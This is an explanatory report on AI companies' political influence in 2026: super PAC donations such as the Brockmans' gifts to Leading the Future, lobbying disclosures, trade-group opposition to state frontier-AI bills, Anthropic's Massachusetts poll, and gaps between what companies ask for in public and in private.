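OpenAI says this money has nothing to do with the company. On 1 June, it wrote in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it had not donated to any super PAC, candidate or campaign, and that the Brockmans had acted personally. But Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) names OpenAI among the companies and people who have together given more than $180 million to super PACs and to nonprofits that can hide their donors. Both statements can be true only if OpenAI gave to a nonprofit, and its denial did not mention nonprofits.

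By the summer of 2026, Brockman's political spending conflicted with OpenAI's policies. OpenAI's federal blueprint, published in June, would have written New York's RAISE Act into national law. That same month, Leading the Future, which Brockman helped fund, was paying for advertising against one of the act's authors.

Stan (2026) argued in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that OpenAI can work through the states while its president, Greg Brockman, funds an effort to override them, without contradiction, because the company expects to help write the rules either way. The argument explains the company's own record better than it explains Brockman's donation. He gave the money in 2025, before OpenAI adopted its plan for the states, and no public evidence shows that the company directed the gift.

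OpenAI's staff criticised the Brockmans' donation to Leading the Future as an attempt by the company's leaders to block AI regulation, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reported that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, showed employees the company's statement on 1 June. Leading the Future had said that the Brockmans would give another $25 million in 2026, but later in June Brockman told staff that he had no plans to do so. He felt "terrible" that the group kept reflecting on OpenAI.

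In July, some OpenAI employees promised a combined total of more than $200,000 of their own money to the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that competes with Leading the Future, Stan reported. The alliance credited pressure inside and outside OpenAI for Brockman's decision. It had an interest in making that claim, but Brockman's message supports it. He does not appear to have said that he changed his mind about AI rules.

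### The Bores race

Alex Bores, a New York legislator, ran for Congress in the Democratic primary for the state's 12th District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to defeat him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, used federal records to calculate a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million, about 42% of what the two networks spent in the primaries.

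Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher. The result is poor evidence that industry money can defeat a supporter of AI regulation, because Bores's side outspent its opponents by nearly two to one and Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which supports state AI rules, pointed out that Leading the Future had not celebrated, and told Axios that the group probably knew it was not responsible for the defeat (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026).

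The spending is better evidence of what the donors wanted. Leading the Future spent millions to stop the legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, a fairly mild law that requires safety plans and incident reports but no outside check. Sledge compares the group's methods with those of the cryptocurrency industry, which built up a large fund in 2024 and used it to punish candidates who favoured strict rules. Such campaigns are partly meant to frighten other legislators, so the $8 million does not measure how much the donors disliked the RAISE Act itself.

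Both networks had less success in the November general election. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the cycle, and most of the Republicans they supported in close races lost. Leading the Future spent its largest sum, $4.8 million, on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

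Leading the Future's fundraising total is harder to establish. In April it claimed that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) put the figure at more than $75 million in June. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the network also routed over $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog alleges broke federal disclosure rules.

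### Meta's committees

Meta funded its super PACs with company money, so they clearly represent the company's views. The Brennan Center reported that Meta pledged tens of millions of dollars to each of two committees. Meta set up one of them, which operates in California, before the state's race for governor. Brian Rice, a Meta vice president, justified it by citing the state's importance to American growth and jobs, according to *Silicon Valley Seeds Pro-AI Super PACs With More Than $100 Million*. A current total for the two committees does not appear to be available.

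Meta's donations are consistent with its opposition to SB 1047 and its refusal to sign the EU code. They are less consistent with its praise for SB 53 in September 2025, the month it launched one of its political committees.

| Donor | Recipient and amount | Can it pay for election campaigns? | Match with the company's public position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Public First Action, $40 million in 2026 | No | Close on transparency and preemption, until its October draft |
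| Dario Amodei, personally | Public First, $1 million in May 2026 | Yes | Close |
| Greg and Anna Brockman, personally | Leading the Future, $25 million in 2025 | Yes | Poor by mid-2026, when OpenAI backed state audits |
| OpenAI employees, personally | Guardrails Alliance, more than $200,000 pledged in July 2026 | Yes | Closer to OpenAI's 2026 position than Brockman's gift |
| Meta | Two committees, tens of millions pledged to each | Yes | Close, apart from its praise for SB 53 |

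### What lobbying reports disclose

American companies must report their federal lobbying every quarter. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other big technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier (POGO, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, 2026).

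The totals differ by source. The headline of 24 Orë's *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026), an Albanian news report, gives a total of almost $6 million for the same three companies. POGO's total may include payments that outside lobbying firms reported separately. The second quarter is the latest with comparable figures for most of the companies, and Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day* covers it. The table compares the second-quarter figures with the 2025 figures in Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025).

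| Company | July–September 2025 | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | $5.8 million | Nearly $6 million | $5.9 million |
| Google (Alphabet) | $3.6 million | $5.3 million | No separate figure found |
| Microsoft | $2 million | About $3 million | No separate figure found |
| Anthropic | No figure found | $1.97 million | Within the $7.5 million joint total |
| OpenAI | No figure found | $1.2 million | Within the $7.5 million joint total |
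| xAI | No figure found | No figure found | No figure found |

Google, Meta and Microsoft also lobby on subjects such as privacy, trade and content moderation, so their lobbying totals don't show how much they spend on AI rules. Anthropic's spending is more closely tied to AI. It spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

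The reports list the subjects lobbyists worked on and the offices they contacted. In the second quarter, for example, Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, and met officials at the White House and the Commerce Department as well as members of Congress. Companies do not have to disclose what they asked for or which side they took. Anthropic could have described its work the same way whether it was promoting the demanding framework it published in June or the weaker bill it later showed to congressional offices. The reports also leave out lobbying of state governments, which passed all the existing frontier AI rules.

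### Trade groups

Some companies have said little about state AI bills while groups they support have opposed the bills. The groups' letters rarely list their members, so connecting a group's position to a particular company is often difficult.

| Group | Frontier rule it opposed | Company with a known tie |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Business Software Alliance | SB 53, 2025 | Microsoft, a member |
| Chamber of Progress | SB 53, 2025; Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Google, a partner |
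| Groups that represent Meta | New York's RAISE Act | Meta |
| CCIA and the Software and Information Industry Association | Massachusetts audits, July 2026 | None named in their letter |

It is unclear whether Anthropic belongs to any of these groups. If it does, its endorsements of SB 53 and the Massachusetts evaluations conflict with the position of an association it helps to fund, and it would face the same questions as Microsoft.

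The Massachusetts letter shows how an industry group can help a company that prefers to stay quiet. On 1 July 2026 the two associations opposed a bill that would have required large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. CCIA (2026) argued that nobody had yet set standards for such auditors or licensed them, and asked the state to study the question first, as Virginia and Connecticut were doing. It also warned about the burden on small businesses and startups, though the audits would have applied only to large developers.

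Two weeks later a Senate committee released a text that proposed a commission to study outside audits, which was close to what the associations wanted. There is no evidence that their letter caused the change, and within days the full Senate added both the audits and the model evaluations that Google and OpenAI went on to oppose. In August Google publicly argued that no standards existed for testing models, much as the associations had argued about auditors. Companies can let an association argue their case first and decide later whether to argue it themselves.

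A company may not agree with everything its association writes, because associations have to satisfy many members and the most reluctant ones may decide what goes into a letter. But a member that disagrees can say so, and Microsoft does not appear to have distanced itself from the alliance's letter against SB 53.

### Anthropic's poll in Massachusetts

Anthropic tried to influence the same Massachusetts bill by paying for a poll. The MassINC Polling Group surveyed 1,264 registered voters by phone, text message and online between 23 June and 1 July. Its report, *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* (2026), found that 75% supported the proposed rules and 13% opposed them. About 90% wanted companies to report an urgent safety problem within 24 hours, and 70% wanted Massachusetts to lead rather than wait for other states.

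The pollster moved the release of the results from 8 July to 20 July, according to State House News Service's *Poll* (2026). The new date was two days before the Senate was due to debate the bill. Anthropic's name was on the poll, so legislators could take its interest into account.

The poll's main weakness is its questions. Almost everyone likes the idea of companies checking whether their safety measures work, and the highlighted results do not cover what voters would give up for it. The list of safety requirements also leaves out the outside evaluations that made the Senate's final text much stricter than other states' laws. The poll therefore shows support for the kind of disclosure rules that OpenAI also accepts, but gives little evidence of how voters view the evaluations over which the two companies disagreed.

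In the same poll, voters' most common main concern about AI was job losses and economic effects, named by 32%. Beauclarine Thomas, who handles Anthropic's relations with state governments, replied that the company was considering a study of unemployment insurance for people who lose work to AI. The company had focused its political effort in Massachusetts on catastrophic risk.

### Requests made in private

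OpenAI's lobbying in Europe is the best-known case of a company asking for less regulation in private than in public. In 2023, Altman was calling for an international agency to oversee AI. That June, TIME published documents showing that OpenAI had asked EU officials in 2022 not to class general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 and DALL-E 2 as high-risk, a label that would have brought strict duties under the AI Act. Under OpenAI's proposal, if a hospital had adapted GPT-3 to decide which patients to treat first, those duties would have applied to the hospital's system but not to the general model that OpenAI sold.

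Altman could have sincerely wanted both an agency for far more powerful future models and lighter rules for the models of 2022. But his public statements gave the impression that OpenAI wanted more regulation, while its private request would have reduced the regulation Europe was writing.

Critics say that Anthropic has weakened bills too. Its changes to SB 1047 removed duties and penalties, but it requested them in a letter that is now public, so critics could compare what it asked for with what it got. It kept its federal draft of October 2026 confidential until Politico published it. That case resembles OpenAI's in Europe, because both companies publicly called for strong oversight and privately sought something weaker. But Anthropic's draft would at least have added new duties, whereas OpenAI was trying to keep its models out of a pending law.

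Less is publicly known about comparable private requests from Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. But the people Wei and colleagues interviewed thought that firms in general were less supportive of regulation in private than in public, so companies without a famous leak are not necessarily more honest.

### Has any company paid for its position?

The Trump administration has treated Anthropic more harshly than any other major AI developer. If it did so because Anthropic supports AI regulation, then that support has hurt the company, and maintaining it would be good evidence of sincerity. The evidence that this was the reason varies from one episode to the next.

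| Action against Anthropic | Stated or reported reason | Link to its views on AI laws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White House adviser David Sacks attacked it publicly, October 2025 | Its role in promoting state AI rules | Shown, in his own words |
| The government put it on a national security blacklist, by June 2026 | It refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons | Not shown; the dispute was about how the government could use its models |
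| The Commerce Department made it withdraw two models, 12 June 2026 | A disagreement over a security vulnerability | Not shown, though the order came two days after it asked Congress not to block state laws |
| The Federal Trade Commission sent it a subpoena, 2026 | Safety incidents | Not shown; OpenAI received one too |

Retaliation is plausible, because the administration has put pressure on other supporters of state rules. Axios reported that earlier in 2026 the White House pushed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop his AI transparency bill. But officials also pressed OpenAI to delay a release in the same summer that they acted against Anthropic, even though OpenAI was then asking Congress for much of the preemption Trump wanted. A government alarmed by models that could find security flaws might have treated both companies this way whatever their politics.

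The withdrawal was probably the most expensive episode. Anthropic lost sales of its best models for nearly three weeks, and foreign customers might reasonably have wondered whether it would happen again. The blacklist shows that the company would accept losses to keep limits on the military use of its models. That is some evidence of its leaders' principles, but a company can refuse to compromise on military use and still bargain over laws on frontier models.

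Anthropic made its second donation to Public First Action five weeks after the withdrawal order. By then it knew that the administration could hurt it, and Trump was urging Congress to override the state laws that the group defended. The timing makes this donation better evidence of commitment than the one in February, though the money was not much of a sacrifice. Anthropic's revenue had reportedly reached an annual rate of $65 billion by August, or $40 million in less than six hours.

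Anthropic may also have gained from its position. Its customers are largely businesses, which may prefer a cautious supplier. Its politics probably help it recruit and keep researchers, since a large share of its staff signed the July petition asking for tools to slow AI development. Its revenue grew more than sevenfold between late 2025 and August 2026, but most of that growth probably came from better models, and no published figures show how many customers chose Anthropic for its reputation rather than its products.

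OpenAI faced a backlash over donations that it says were not its own. A boycott campaign called QuitGPT claimed that 700,000 people had pledged to give up ChatGPT over Brockman's donations, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026), but pledges don't show how many people cancelled subscriptions. The trouble with employees was more serious, since the company had to publish a statement disowning the group, and Brockman, OpenAI's president, stopped giving.

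Meta, Google and Microsoft do not seem to have faced comparable consequences for opposing frontier rules or staying silent about them. Neither has xAI, which paid lawyers to fight three states but had the Justice Department's support in two of the cases.
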